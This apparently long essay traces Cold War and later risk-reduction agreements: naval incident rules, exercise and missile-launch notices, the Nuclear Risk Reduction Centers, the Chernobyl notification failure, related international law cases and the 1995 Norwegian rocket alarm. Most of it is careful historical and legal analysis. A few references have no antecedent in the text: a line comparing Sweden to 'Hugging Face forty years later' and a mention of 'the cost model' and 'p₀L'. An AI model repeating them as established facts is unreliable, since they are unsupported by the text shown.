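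In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States alleged that Soviet ships and aircraft had broken the rules eight times in just over two weeks around the USS Harlan County, which was in the Barents Sea to observe a Soviet exercise. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual meeting. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the meeting was where the United States could seek redress, and that postponing it might let the Soviet side claim a breach and demand new negotiations. The Americans went to Moscow in May and raised the complaints, but cut back on the socialising. In repeated-game terms, the navies complained about lapses but forgave them and kept the arrangement going.

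### Incidents at sea before and after 1972

Pedrozo, citing the retired admiral Eric McVadon, reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement's entry into force, a figure its supporters often use. Chance alone is a poor explanation for a drop that large. If incidents happened independently at a steady average rate of 70 a year, two yearly counts would typically differ by about 12, not 60. Incidents tend to cluster, which makes the swings larger, but probably not five times larger.

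Other changes may have caused some of the fall. The U.S. Naval Institute describes the agreement as part of Nixon's wider effort to improve relations with Moscow, and two governments trying to get along would probably have told their captains to behave better even without an agreement. The deadliest encounters had also become rarer before 1972. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) quotes Winkler's finding that air clashes between 1945 and 1960 killed more than 100 American and Soviet airmen. Satellites later took over some of the spying that had brought those aircraft close to the other side's borders.

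The counts are uncertain. Winkler's history of these confrontations lists some 250 encounters, according to Bogart's review, *Incidents at Sea*. At 100 a year, the two navies would have reached that total in two and a half years, so either the list is selective or the two counts use different definitions. The U.S. Navy was still complaining in 2022 that its units underreported incidents with Russia. But the agreement gave commanders a new reason to report incidents, which would tend to raise the count after 1972, so the true fall may have been larger than the figures suggest.

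The best evidence that the agreement itself helped is that both sides changed specific behaviour after complaints. In 1983 the Navy Secretary, John Lehman, told reporters that when some form of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting and it stopped. The Americans changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers after Soviet officers complained. Lehman was not a neutral witness. In 1985, when relations between the two governments were still poor, he also said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If better relations had caused the whole improvement, it should have faded when they worsened. Pedrozo adds that nearly 150 American and Soviet warships were in the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 without a serious incident between them.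 The agreement probably did reduce incidents, but nobody can say how much of the fall from 100 to 40 it caused.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement could not stop an incident that a government wanted. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that were asserting a right of passage through waters the Soviet Union claimed off Crimea. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* responds to the objection that such cases prove the agreement ineffective by arguing that it still made incidents fewer and less severe. The 1988 incident was also a legal dispute about who could sail where, which rules of good seamanship for the high seas could not have settled.

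### Troop exercises, 1975 and 1986

On land, an army gathering for an exercise can look much like one gathering for an invasion. SIPRI (2019), the Stockholm peace research institute, traces the all-European approach to confidence-building to the huge forces that faced each other in Central Europe during the Cold War. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to announce manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead, or as early as possible if they were arranged at shorter notice.

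A notice went to all the other participants through diplomatic channels and had to give the exercise's name and purpose, the states taking part, the type and number of forces, the area and the dates. A state whose territory extended beyond Europe had to announce only manoeuvres within 250 km of a frontier facing or shared with another European participant. This exception helped the Soviet Union most, because it left out most Soviet territory. The commitment was voluntary, and states could choose whether to invite observers. In 1981 the Soviet Union announced a very large exercise, Zapad-81, without stating how many troops would take part, and the United States accused it of breaking its promise.

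The Stockholm Document of 1986 closed many of these gaps. It doubled the notice period to 42 days and lowered the threshold for notice to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks in most cases, and 3,000 troops for amphibious landings and parachute assaults. It covered all of Europe as far as the Urals. States had to invite observers to exercises of 17,000 troops or more and exchange calendars of the next year's exercises by 15 November. They also had to accept up to three inspections a year on their territory, with inspectors arriving within 36 hours of a request. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk under this rule in August 1987.

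The document made an exception for alerts called without warning to the troops involved, which a state had to announce only when they began. It barred a state from holding an exercise with more than 40,000 troops unless the exercise had been in the calendar by the previous 15 November. An exercise with more than 75,000 troops had to be announced a year before that, so one with 80,000 troops in September 1990 needed an announcement by November 1988. These rules still allowed huge exercises, but they barred a government from organising one suddenly during a crisis, when it would have frightened the neighbours most.

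### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987

In 1983 Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, who had signed the 1972 agreement, proposed crisis centres in Washington and Moscow. That September the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, chose not to escalate the alert. A launch notice could not have helped him, because there had been no launch. In November Soviet officials misread a NATO nuclear exercise, Able Archer 83, as possible preparation for a real strike. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes how these events added to the pressure for risk reduction.

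President Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed in 1985 to have experts study the idea, and their foreign ministers signed the agreement on 15 September 1987. It created the *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, a pair of offices that exchange treaty notices. The United States put its centre in the State Department, and the Soviet Union put its own in the Ministry of Defence. The senators had wanted centres with a broader role, where the two sides could discuss nuclear doctrine and manage incidents of nuclear terrorism. Some American commentators blamed the Reagan administration for the narrower result. But according to CIA reports from the talks, cited by Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the Americans suggested various roles and the Soviet delegation insisted on keeping to nuclear matters.

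Much of the Conference on Disarmament's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1988) is about equipment. Under it, the centres exchanged faxes at 4,800 bits per second over two satellite circuits, one American-backed and one Soviet. The machines scrambled each message by combining it with random data from floppy disks, and each government delivered this data to the other through its embassy. Each side wrote in its own language. A separate typed link let the operators coordinate transmissions and kept a printed record.

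At first the centres handled only the missile notices that the 1971 and 1972 agreements already required. The agreement also let each side send other messages as a sign of goodwill. All messages were confidential unless both sides agreed otherwise.

The Washington centre began work on 1 April 1988. It sent its first treaty notice five days later and received its first from Moscow on 2 June, according to the U.S. Department of State's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). The two centres exchanged about 1,800 messages by the end of that year. Nearly all concerned inspections and other business under the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, and few were launch notices. This routine traffic was useful because staff who handle messages every day are more likely to notice a fault in the line before an important notice arrives.

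### Every long-range launch, 1988

By then the two sides had already negotiated most of a better rule on launches. In 1982 Reagan had proposed advance notice of every test of a long-range missile, from land or sea, in any direction. The proposal became part of the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), and both delegations put very similar wording into the joint draft treaty. But the treaty, which was to cut the two countries' arsenals, was far from ready.

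In mid-May 1988, two weeks before Reagan was due in Moscow, the United States proposed taking the launch notices out of START and signing them separately. The White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988) gives as the reason that the two sides already agreed on this point. The need for something to sign at the summit probably also helped. The Soviet side accepted on 29 May with a draft very like the American one, and the foreign ministers signed the agreement two days later. START was not signed until July 1991 and did not enter into force until December 1994, so the separation brought full launch notices more than six years earlier. The notices also no longer depended on START's survival, and the 1988 agreement was still in force in 2026.

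The earlier agreements had covered only some launches. SALT II, a 1979 nuclear arms treaty, would have filled some of the gaps, but it left out submarine missiles, and President Carter shelved it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* describes the gaps, and the following table shows how they affected four kinds of test.

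| Planned test | 1971 agreement | 1972 agreement | SALT II (never in force) | 1988 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One land-based missile, inside own territory | No notice | No notice | No notice | Notice |
| Several land-based missiles, inside own territory | No notice | No notice | Notice | Notice |
| Land-based missile over the high seas, away from the other party | No notice | Danger area only | Notice | Notice |
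| Submarine missile over the high seas, away from the other party | No notice | Danger area only | No notice | Notice |

The 1988 agreement requires each party to notify the other through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers at least 24 hours before a launch, giving the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. The notice stays valid for four days, counting from the planned date, and during that time the party can postpone or cancel the launch without sending another message.

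A notice of a submarine launch has to name only a quarter of an ocean or a body of water such as a sea or bay, because a navy will not reveal where its missile submarines are. The notice must also give coordinates for the impact area, either the corners of a zone or the centre and radius of a circle, but the notifying party decides how large the area is. The agreement does not require notices to state the hour of launch or the type of missile, and it does not cover shorter-range missiles.

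The 1991 START treaty also covered long-range missiles that carried objects into the upper atmosphere or space, and it required notices to state the radio frequencies on which a missile would broadcast its measurements in flight and whether the broadcast would be encrypted. A warning crew does not need these details to recognise a test, but they helped the other side's engineers record the broadcast and learn how the missile performed. The same notice therefore helped to reassure the other side and to check compliance with the treaty.

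### A submarine missile test, step by step

Suppose the Soviet navy plans to fire a missile on 12 June 1989 from a submarine in the Barents Sea, north of Norway and Russia, at its test range on Kamchatka. Between 7 and 9 June, the Soviet authorities publish notices to mariners and airmen that close the waters around the launch point and those where spent rocket stages will fall. A Norwegian trawler captain can learn from the notices which waters to avoid, but they do not have to include the reason.

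By 11 June, the centre in Moscow faxes Washington a notice in Russian. It gives the launch date, names the Barents Sea as the launch area, and specifies the centre and radius of a circle on Kamchatka. The notice is valid from 12 to 15 June. If a fault on the submarine delays the launch to 14 June, Moscow need not send another notice, but it must do so if the delay runs to 16 June.

In Washington, an officer at the centre translates the notice into English and passes it to the government agencies that need it. The centres work round the clock, and Gottemoeller and Zhukov report that their staff now check the line with each other every two hours. The notice can prevent a false alarm only if it reaches the people who run the warning system. If it gets no further than the State Department, the radar crews will not be warned, even though both governments have kept the agreement.

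On 14 June the submarine fires. American satellites detect the heat of the rocket's exhaust soon after the missile leaves the water, and radars may pick it up later in its flight. Governments keep most of what happens next secret, but officers can check the launch against the notice. They can see whether it falls within the four days, whether it came from the Barents Sea, and whether the missile is heading for the circle on Kamchatka. The direction is soon clear, because a missile fired from the Barents Sea sets off north-east to reach Kamchatka and north-west to reach Washington.

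If all the details match the notice, the officers have good reason to treat the launch as the announced test, without relying only on Moscow's word. A government planning an attack could announce a test first, but within the first minutes of flight the officers would see that 50 missiles, or even one that turned towards North America, didn't match a notice for one missile aimed at Kamchatka. Those minutes would still help an attacker, which is one reason for warning crews to keep watching a launch after a notice has arrived.

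The arrangement also makes a Soviet launch without notice more alarming than it would have been before 1988, because Washington expects a notice before every test. A lost or misdirected notice can therefore leave both countries worse off than if they had never agreed to exchange notices.

### Bomber exercises and dangerous military activities, 1989

Two more agreements followed in 1989. The foreign ministers signed the first in Wyoming in September. Each calendar year, each side must give the other at least 14 days' notice, through the risk reduction centres, of the start of one major strategic exercise involving heavy bombers, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises*. A government that holds three such exercises in a year can therefore leave two unannounced, and the notice need not include the exercise's size,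 location or length. The agreement would probably not have covered Able Archer 83, which was a NATO exercise in the procedures for using nuclear weapons.

The other, the Dangerous Military Activities Agreement, came out of discussions in 1987. In them Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior American officer, suggested a forum like the navies' annual meeting to discuss confrontations on land and in territorial waters. *Reducing the Risk of Dangerous Military Activities*, from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University, describes the negotiations as the first of their kind led by military officers. Crowe and his Soviet counterpart, General Mikhail Moiseyev, signed the agreement in Moscow on 12 June 1989, and it took effect at the start of 1990.

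The agreement covers four activities by armed forces operating close to each other in peacetime: straying into the other side's territory, harmful use of lasers, hampering the other side in a "Special Caution Area", and harmful interference with its command networks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd*, American officials gave the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq war as an example of what could be such an area, and said the laser rule applied to tests and exercises. Each party must take measures to prevent all four activities, and detailed articles explain what troops should do if one happens anyway.

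*Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities*, published by the United Nations in 1990, includes an article on lasers. Troops who intend to use a laser that could injure the other side's personnel or damage its equipment "shall attempt to notify" the people concerned, and must take appropriate safety measures in any case. If people on the other side think a laser is endangering them, they must immediately try to make contact and ask for it to stop. The unit using the laser must then investigate and switch it off if it could in fact cause harm.

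A party that gives a warning must still stop if its activity proves dangerous. Suppose an American captain warns a Soviet pilot that the ship is about to test a laser rangefinder, which measures distance with a beam that can damage eyes. The pilot cannot forbid the test. But if the pilot radios that the beam is hitting the cockpit, the captain must check, and must stop the test if there is a danger. Because the Americans judge the danger themselves, a captain who doubts the complaint can keep the laser on, at least until the case reaches senior officers.

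Officials described the agreement as dealing only with unintentional acts. That is accurate for crossing a border, which the text covers only when it is unintentional, but the laser article applies when a unit intends to use a laser, though not to cause injury.

The article on command networks requires no advance notice of interference. The agreement defines interference broadly, as anything that hampers, interrupts or limits the systems a party uses to control its personnel and equipment. Radio jamming fits the definition, and so would a modern computer attack that cut off a unit's communications. But the article's duties apply only to interference that could harm people or damage equipment, so they don't cover quietly listening in. A unit that detects such interference may tell the other side if it believes the other side is responsible. If the other side finds that its own activities are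 the cause, it must act quickly to end the interference.

Under this rule, the affected party must discover the problem and guess its source before anyone has to act. The suspected party then investigates itself, and the agreement gives nobody else a right to check the result. The rule is better suited to accidents, such as a powerful transmitter drowning out a neighbour's radios, than to a deliberate operation that one side would deny.

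Under this agreement, commanders speak to each other directly on agreed radio frequencies, such as 121.5 MHz between aircraft, instead of sending notices through the risk reduction centres, because a pilot with a laser beam in the cockpit cannot wait for a fax and a translation. If the radio fails, they use flags, lights or other signals. Information about incidents then goes through the defence attachés, and a Joint Military Commission meets at least once a year to review each side's compliance. The agreement excludes spacecraft. It also preserves the right of self-defence, so a commander who believes an attack has begun can set the procedures aside.

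### Whether notices license dangerous activity

Critics can object that advance notice leaves the dangerous activity in place and may even make it respectable. The 1988 agreement sets no limit on missile tests. It requires only that each side announce each launch a day ahead, and it gives the recipient no right to object. The Stockholm Document allows very large exercises only if the state holding them gives notice. A government that has accepted such notices for years may also find it harder to complain about the activities they announce. Emanuel Margolis raised a similar objection to the Pacific danger areas in 1955.

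Defenders reply that the notices had a different purpose. *Reimagining Risk Reduction* (2025), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, explains that Cold War risk reduction worked mainly by making activities that might look threatening less ambiguous and by giving each side ways to clear up suspicious situations. This is a good answer for missile tests. An unarmed missile that lands on its own side's test range does the other country no physical harm. The main danger is that someone mistakes it for an attack, and a notice reduces that danger without reducing the number of tests. It also seems unlikely that either side tested more missiles because it could announce the tests, since the armed forces needed them to develop new missiles and check old ones.

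The reply is weaker where the activity itself can injure people. A sailor dazzled by a searchlight is in danger even if everyone understands what is happening. The negotiators seem to have accepted this part of the objection, since the 1972 agreement and the Dangerous Military Activities Agreement banned or limited such acts and relied on notice only for the rest.

It is much harder to show that the notices prevented a war, because a false alarm that never happened leaves no record. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the centres have been effective, but they concede that counting messages does not prove it and that little public evidence links the centres to the absence of accidental escalation. The case for launch notices therefore rests mainly on how few resources they require and how clearly they address a known source of confusion. For the 1972 agreement, there is at least evidence of fewer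 incidents.

Outsiders got much less from the arrangement. The two governments exchanged launch notices confidentially, so a third country with its own radars, or a fishing crew near the impact area, had to rely on the public notices to mariners and airmen, which did not have to mention a missile.

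## Chernobyl and the legal duty to warn other countries, 1986 to 2010

By 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union had promised to tell each other about dangerous accidents with nuclear weapons, but no treaty required either of them to tell Sweden or Poland about an accident at a power station.

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a turbine slowing down after a power cut could keep the cooling pumps going until the diesel generators started. They were holding the reactor at an unstable low power, and when they pressed the emergency shutdown button, a flaw in the control rods briefly raised the power instead of cutting it. At about 1:24 a.m., explosions destroyed the reactor and threw radioactive material high into the air. The planners had treated the experiment as a test of electrical equipment, so they had seen no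 reason to warn anyone outside the station.

### Almost three days without notice

On Sunday afternoon Soviet officials evacuated Pripyat, a town of nearly 50,000 people beside the plant, but they still told no other government.

The alarm came from Sweden on Monday morning. A monitor at the entrance to the Forsmark nuclear plant, 60 miles north of Stockholm, detected increasing radioactivity on people walking through it (Jensen and Lindhe, *Monitoring the fallout*). Greenwald (1986), in *Deadly Meltdown*, puts the first signs at 9 a.m. The managers suspected a leak from one of their own reactors and sent all but essential staff to an assembly point ten kilometres away. Kyiv Post's *The discovery* puts the number sent away at about 800, while a radio broadcast from the time, quoted in RFE/RL's *Chernobyl a radioactive emergency alarm has come from Denmark*, put it at about 600.

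Staff at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant checked inside its chimney. When the plant's radiology supervisor telephoned another Swedish nuclear company, managers there thought the radioactivity was coming from one of their own laboratories, according to WISE International's *Accident and immediate consequences*. By about 3:30 p.m. the Swedes had ruled out Forsmark. The wind had been blowing from the east, and by 6 p.m., according to a timeline from Laka, a Dutch anti-nuclear archive, they had established that the fallout came from a reactor and not from a weapons test.

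Swedish officials spent the day demanding information from Moscow, according to press reports recounted in Bowdoin College's *Chernobyl in the News*. At about 8 p.m., Radio Moscow broadcast a 44-word statement that acknowledged a damaged reactor and injured people but gave no date for the accident and no radiation figures. Christensen (1986), in *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident*, called the statement unprecedented. It came more than 66 hours after the explosion. Sweden, like Hugging Face forty years later, had found the problem before the responsible party admitted it.

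The cloud took more than a day to reach Scandinavia, so a message on Saturday morning would have arrived first. It would have spared Forsmark an evacuation and a search for a nonexistent leak. It would also have given health officials time to hand out iodine tablets, which stop the thyroid gland from absorbing radioactive iodine but work best if taken before exposure or within a few hours of it. Poland began distributing iodine on 29 April, after the cloud had arrived, and eventually gave it to about 18 million people. Farmers could have kept their cows indoors on stored feed while the radioactive iodine on the grass decayed. Half of it decays every eight days, so only an eighth would have remained after 24 days.

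Earlier notice would have helped less with caesium, which stays in the soil for decades and contaminated Swedish reindeer and Norwegian sheep for years. Doses in Scandinavia were mostly low, so a warning would probably have prevented few illnesses there. The worst harm to the public fell on children in Soviet Ukraine, Belarus and Russia who drank contaminated milk and later developed thyroid cancer. They needed a warning from their own government, which a duty to notify foreign states would not have required.

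### The Early Notification Convention

Five months to the day after the Chernobyl explosion, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civil nuclear energy, adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The treaty needed the consent of only three states and took effect a month later. The Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) counted 133 parties, and the treaty's entry in Verdragenbank, a Dutch government database, lists Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan as joining in 2025.

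Under Article 1 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, as reproduced by the Centre for International Law (1986), the duty applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material has crossed or could cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The article covers nuclear reactors anywhere, fuel plants, waste stores, transport, and radioactive sources used in hospitals and laboratories or to power spacecraft. It includes private operators, but their government must send the notice.

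The words "likely" and "may" mean that a government cannot wait until fallout has landed abroad to report an accident. But Article 1 doesn't say what dose or quantity counts as significant, and the state that had the accident judges this first, so a government that wants to keep an accident quiet can decide that it is too small to report.

Under Article 2, the state must "forthwith" report what happened, when and where to the IAEA and to every state that the release has affected or might affect. It must then promptly send whatever information would help those states limit the harm. Under Article 5, this includes the suspected cause, the expected course of the accident, the make-up, quantity and height of the release, the weather, monitoring results, and the protective measures the state is taking at home. With the height and the weather, a Swedish forecaster could have worked out where the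 cloud was heading, and with the make-up, doctors could have judged whether iodine tablets were worth giving. The state has to provide only the information it has at the time, but it must keep updating it. Under Article 6, it must also answer follow-up questions promptly, as far as it reasonably can.

Article 7 requires each party to name a contact point that others can reach at any hour. The IAEA keeps the list and, under Article 4, passes each notice on to other governments.

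Article 1 of the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which sets out when notice is mandatory, does not cover nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, states "may notify" others of accidents outside Article 1, so a repeat of the Castle Bravo test would create no duty under the treaty. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states declared that they intended to report weapons accidents voluntarily. The Soviet Union and the United States were bound by their 1971 agreement to notify each other of a weapons accident that risked war, but neither had a firm duty to notify a third country downwind.

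The Convention also has no provision on advance notice. Even today, it would not require an operator or its government to announce a risky reactor test, only to report promptly if the test went wrong.

Article 11 allows one party to take another to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice if they cannot settle a dispute within a year, but it also lets states opt out. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (2022) lists Belarus, which received much of Chernobyl's fallout, among the states that have done so. Belarus insists that every party to a dispute must agree before it goes to court.

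Two later episodes raised the question of which releases have enough "significance" to require notice. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan informed the IAEA on the first day. But in April the plant's operator deliberately discharged about 10,000 tonnes of weakly radioactive water into the Pacific, and South Korea complained that it had received no proper warning. The Japanese government maintained that the discharge would not cause significant harm across borders and so created no duty to notify. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. French and German experts traced it to the southern Urals region, but Russia denied any accident at its nuclear complex there, and no state gave notice of a release. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger health, so even a government that admitted the release might have argued that Article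 1 did not apply.

The Convention has probably done more through its routine procedures than through its legal force. The national contact authorities meet regularly, and the IAEA held one of these meetings as part of its review of emergency response after Fukushima. Governments now know whom to call and what to say, but one that does not want to give notice can still stay silent, at least until someone else's monitors detect the fallout.

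### What a state knew: the Corfu Channel

The general law on warning is older than the Convention. On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in a channel that the Royal Navy had swept and believed safe. Britain argued that Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's help. The International Court of Justice (1949) found too little proof of this claim and never established who had laid them. It held Albania responsible because Albania had known about the mines and given no warning.

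The court refused to assume that a state knows everything that happens on its territory. But because a victim can rarely collect evidence inside another country, the court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, provided that it left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had been watching the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers that May. The court's experts estimated that the minelayers had needed at least two hours and had passed within about 500 metres of the shore. In the experts' test on a moonless night, observers at one of the lookout posts could hear a small, blacked-out motor ship at 1,800 metres and see it at up to about 1,900. The court concluded that the Albanians must have known about the minelaying. *Corfu Channel Case*, a journal note, records that the Soviet judge, Krylov, dissented on this point. He objected to condemning a state on probabilities.

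Albania's lookouts had reported the British ships at about 1 p.m., almost two hours before the first explosion. The court accepted that if someone had laid the mines only the night before, Albania might not have had time to notify shipping in general, but Albania could still have signalled the approaching ships. A state that learns of a danger too late to tell everyone must therefore still warn those heading towards it.

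This rule does little to help an affected party when the experimenter doesn't know of the danger. It does make it harder for an experimenter to pretend not to know, because a court can infer knowledge from what the experimenter could have seen.

### What a state ought to have known: the articles of 2001

The International Law Commission (2001) extended the duty to warn to the planning stage. Under its articles, a state must require operators to get permission for any activity that risks significant harm abroad, and must base its decision on an assessment of that risk. If the assessment finds such a risk, the state must send the assessment and the supporting technical information to the states likely to be affected, and wait for their response before deciding. It must also prepare emergency plans and, in an emergency, notify those states without delay by the fastest means it has.

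The Commission defined the risk by combining the probability of an accident with its size, much as the expected loss p₀L does in the cost model. The definition covers a high chance of significant harm and a low chance of disaster, but not a very low chance of merely significant harm. "Significant" harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. The Commission gave no figures, leaving risks to be judged case by case.

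Under the articles, whether an activity carries a legal risk depends on what a "properly informed observer" would have known at the time, so an activity can carry one even if the people running it underestimated the danger or were unaware of it. The state must also keep looking for risks. The Commission's example is a reservoir that was safe when built but became dangerous after an earthquake. But the state is not responsible for failing to prevent a danger that no properly informed observer could have seen.

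Chernobyl would probably have failed to meet this standard. In 1983 Soviet engineers at another plant found that the control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power, but nobody properly warned the operators at Chernobyl. The knowledge therefore existed within the state, even though the people running the turbine test lacked it. It is less clear that the articles would have required notice of the turbine test itself. The duty applies to the activity as a whole, here the power station, and to any "major change" in it. A government could have argued that one night's test was not a major change.

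The Commission shared the Lake Lanoux tribunal's worry that neighbours could abuse a veto. It added that the activities are lawful and often important to the host state's economy. But the host must not treat the talks as a formality. The two sides should consider, for example, whether the activity could take place elsewhere or by safer means, and whether the neighbour would help pay for extra precautions. If the talks fail and the host goes ahead, the neighbour keeps any legal claims it had, and the host will find it much harder to argue later that it had not been warned of the danger.

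The articles are not a treaty. The United Nations General Assembly took note of them (Pemmaraju 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*), and the International Law Commission's page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no convention based on them. Some of the duties still bind states because they restate customary law, but states can dispute which ones.

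### Notice before building: Pulp Mills

A 1975 treaty between Argentina and Uruguay sets out a much more exact procedure for the River Uruguay, which the two states share. The International Court of Justice (2010) described the procedure in its judgment. A state planning works that could affect the river must first inform a joint commission, CARU, which has 30 days to decide whether the plan might seriously damage the other state's interests. If CARU decides that it might, or cannot agree, the planning state must notify its neighbour through CARU and send technical details. The neighbour then has 180 days to respond. If it objects, it must give technical reasons and suggest changes, and the two states have another 180 days to reach agreement before either can go to court. A disputed project can therefore spend more than a year in this procedure.

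Uruguay authorised two large pulp mills on its bank of the river, in October 2003 and February 2005, without giving CARU the information it had repeatedly requested. Argentina received the environmental assessments only after the authorisations. *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), a press release from the International Court of Justice, reports that the judges found by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had broken its duties of notice and negotiation. They found by eleven votes to three that it had not broken its duties to protect the river, because the evidence did not show that the one mill in operation had caused harm.

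Argentina wanted the court to order the dismantling of that mill, which had been running since November 2007 (Payne 2010). The court refused, awarded no compensation, and held that declaring the breach was enough. It also rejected Argentina's argument that Uruguay had to stop building until the court ruled. The court held that Uruguay could not build during negotiations but could once they had failed, in February 2006. Argentina's reading would have let either state block a project for as long as a lawsuit lasted, nearly four years in this case.

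The treaty deals well with a builder who does not recognise the danger. The first message to CARU has to contain only enough for CARU to decide whether the project needs the full procedure, not a measurement of the effect on the river. A joint body, rather than the builder, therefore judges the risk first. But most pairs of states have no such body, and the builder still has to realise that the plan might affect the river.

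The time limits bind only Argentina and Uruguay, but other parts of the judgment apply more widely. The court linked the duty to inform to the customary principle that states must prevent harm to each other, as the International Law Observer's *ICJ delivers judgment in Pulp Mills dispute* explains. It also held that general international law requires an environmental assessment before an activity that may cause harm across a border. It found that the agreements Argentina relied on created no duty to consult the people living nearby. The 2001 articles, however, ask states to inform the people at risk, including those abroad, and find out their views.

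### Private operators

All these duties bind states, which seldom face consequences for breaking them. No government brought a claim against the Soviet Union over Chernobyl. Albania lost the Corfu Channel case in 1949 but did not agree to pay until 1992. In the Nuclear Tests cases, the court avoided ruling on whether France's fallout was lawful.

The 2001 articles also cover only physical consequences. The harm must follow from the activity by "a natural law", not from someone's later decision. A software experiment that wrecked machinery abroad might be covered, but one that only copied a foreign company's files probably would not be.

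Still, there is a good argument that these rules set a standard of care for private activity, because a state has to supervise the companies under its control. After a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse polluted the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland accepted that it had failed to regulate the industry with due diligence. The International Law Commission cites this case and the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, which concerned a warship that a private British shipyard had built for the Confederacy. Britain said that it owed only the care governments ordinarily take at home. The tribunal objected that a government whose laws are too weak to prevent such harm has a duty to change them. By that reasoning, a government cannot excuse itself because its laws do not yet cover a new kind of experiment. Cavoski (2013) examines whether Japan had met its duties under a separate treaty on nuclear safety before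 the accident at Fukushima, where a private company ran the plant.

Under international law, the articles are addressed to governments, not companies, and they leave each state to decide what a risk assessment must contain. But a national court or regulator deciding whether a company was careful needs something to compare the company's conduct with. The articles describe what a government would expect of a careful operator: an assessment of who outside might suffer, early notice to them, an emergency plan, and a fast warning if the plan fails. The comparison is most useful against a company that could have foreseen the danger and skipped these steps. It is much less useful where experts disagree about whether the danger exists, because the articles do not settle how much evidence of a risk is enough to require notice.

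## Launch notices and nuclear test moratoria after the Cold War, 1992 to 2026

On 21 December 1994 the Norwegian foreign ministry wrote to the embassies in Oslo about three scientific rockets due to fly from Andøya, on Norway's northern coast. The launches could take place on any morning from 15 January to 10 February, and the letter gave coordinates for where each stage would fall. On 25 January 1995 Norway launched the largest of the three, a four-stage Black Brant XII with instruments to study the northern lights. Russian early-warning crews did not recognise it and raised the alarm.

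Norway had given five weeks' notice, so the failure probably happened inside the Russian government. EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, reports that the scientists had notified thirty countries, including Russia, but that the information never reached the Russian radar technicians. The letter may have got lost between ministries, or the military may have received it but nobody noticed that this rocket was much bigger than any of the 600 or more that had flown from Andøya before.

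The letter was mainly a warning to shipping. It named the rocket but did not give its altitude or speed. It gave a launch period of 27 days, compared with four days for a notice under the 1988 US-Soviet agreement. It also said that no reply was necessary, so the Norwegians could not learn that the radar crews were not expecting the launch.

### How dangerous the alarm was

The rocket flew much like an American Trident missile launched from a submarine. Even a single rocket concerned Russian officers because they thought the United States might open an attack by exploding one warhead at high altitude to blind their radars.

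Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects widely differing accounts of what happened next. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase, which connects the president to the military command, for the first time. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the alert went automatically up to the briefcase but was over in minutes and reportedly never reached missile crews. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that the alert reached Yeltsin that day. He finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene a day later, and he rates the danger at 3 out of 10.

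The calmer accounts are more convincing. Podvig points out that the Russian system is not designed to launch anything in response to a single missile, and its standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory. Officials also had reasons to exaggerate. The war in Chechnya was making the Russian army look weak, and the services that ran the warning system were trying to stop a rival service from taking it over. Still, relations with the West were fairly good in January 1995, and the same mistake in a year like 1983 would have been more dangerous.

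### Wider notices, 1998 to 2009

The alarm strengthened the case for going beyond the 1988 agreement, which covers only American and Russian long-range missiles. In September 1998 Yeltsin and President Clinton promised to share what their early-warning systems detected, and in June 2000 the two countries agreed to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Under the plan, which Alberque and colleagues describe, 16 Americans and 19 Russians would staff the centre round the clock. Each side would report the launches its own sensors detected, giving the time, type of missile, launch area, direction and expected point of impact. Later phases would add shorter-range missiles and more launches by other countries.

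Such a centre might have ended the 1995 alarm sooner. EUCOM's commander, General George Joulwan, knew about the Norwegian launch, and an American officer with the same information could have explained it to the Russians there. Russians who seriously feared an American attack would have had little reason to trust an American's word, but they could have compared the American data with their own.

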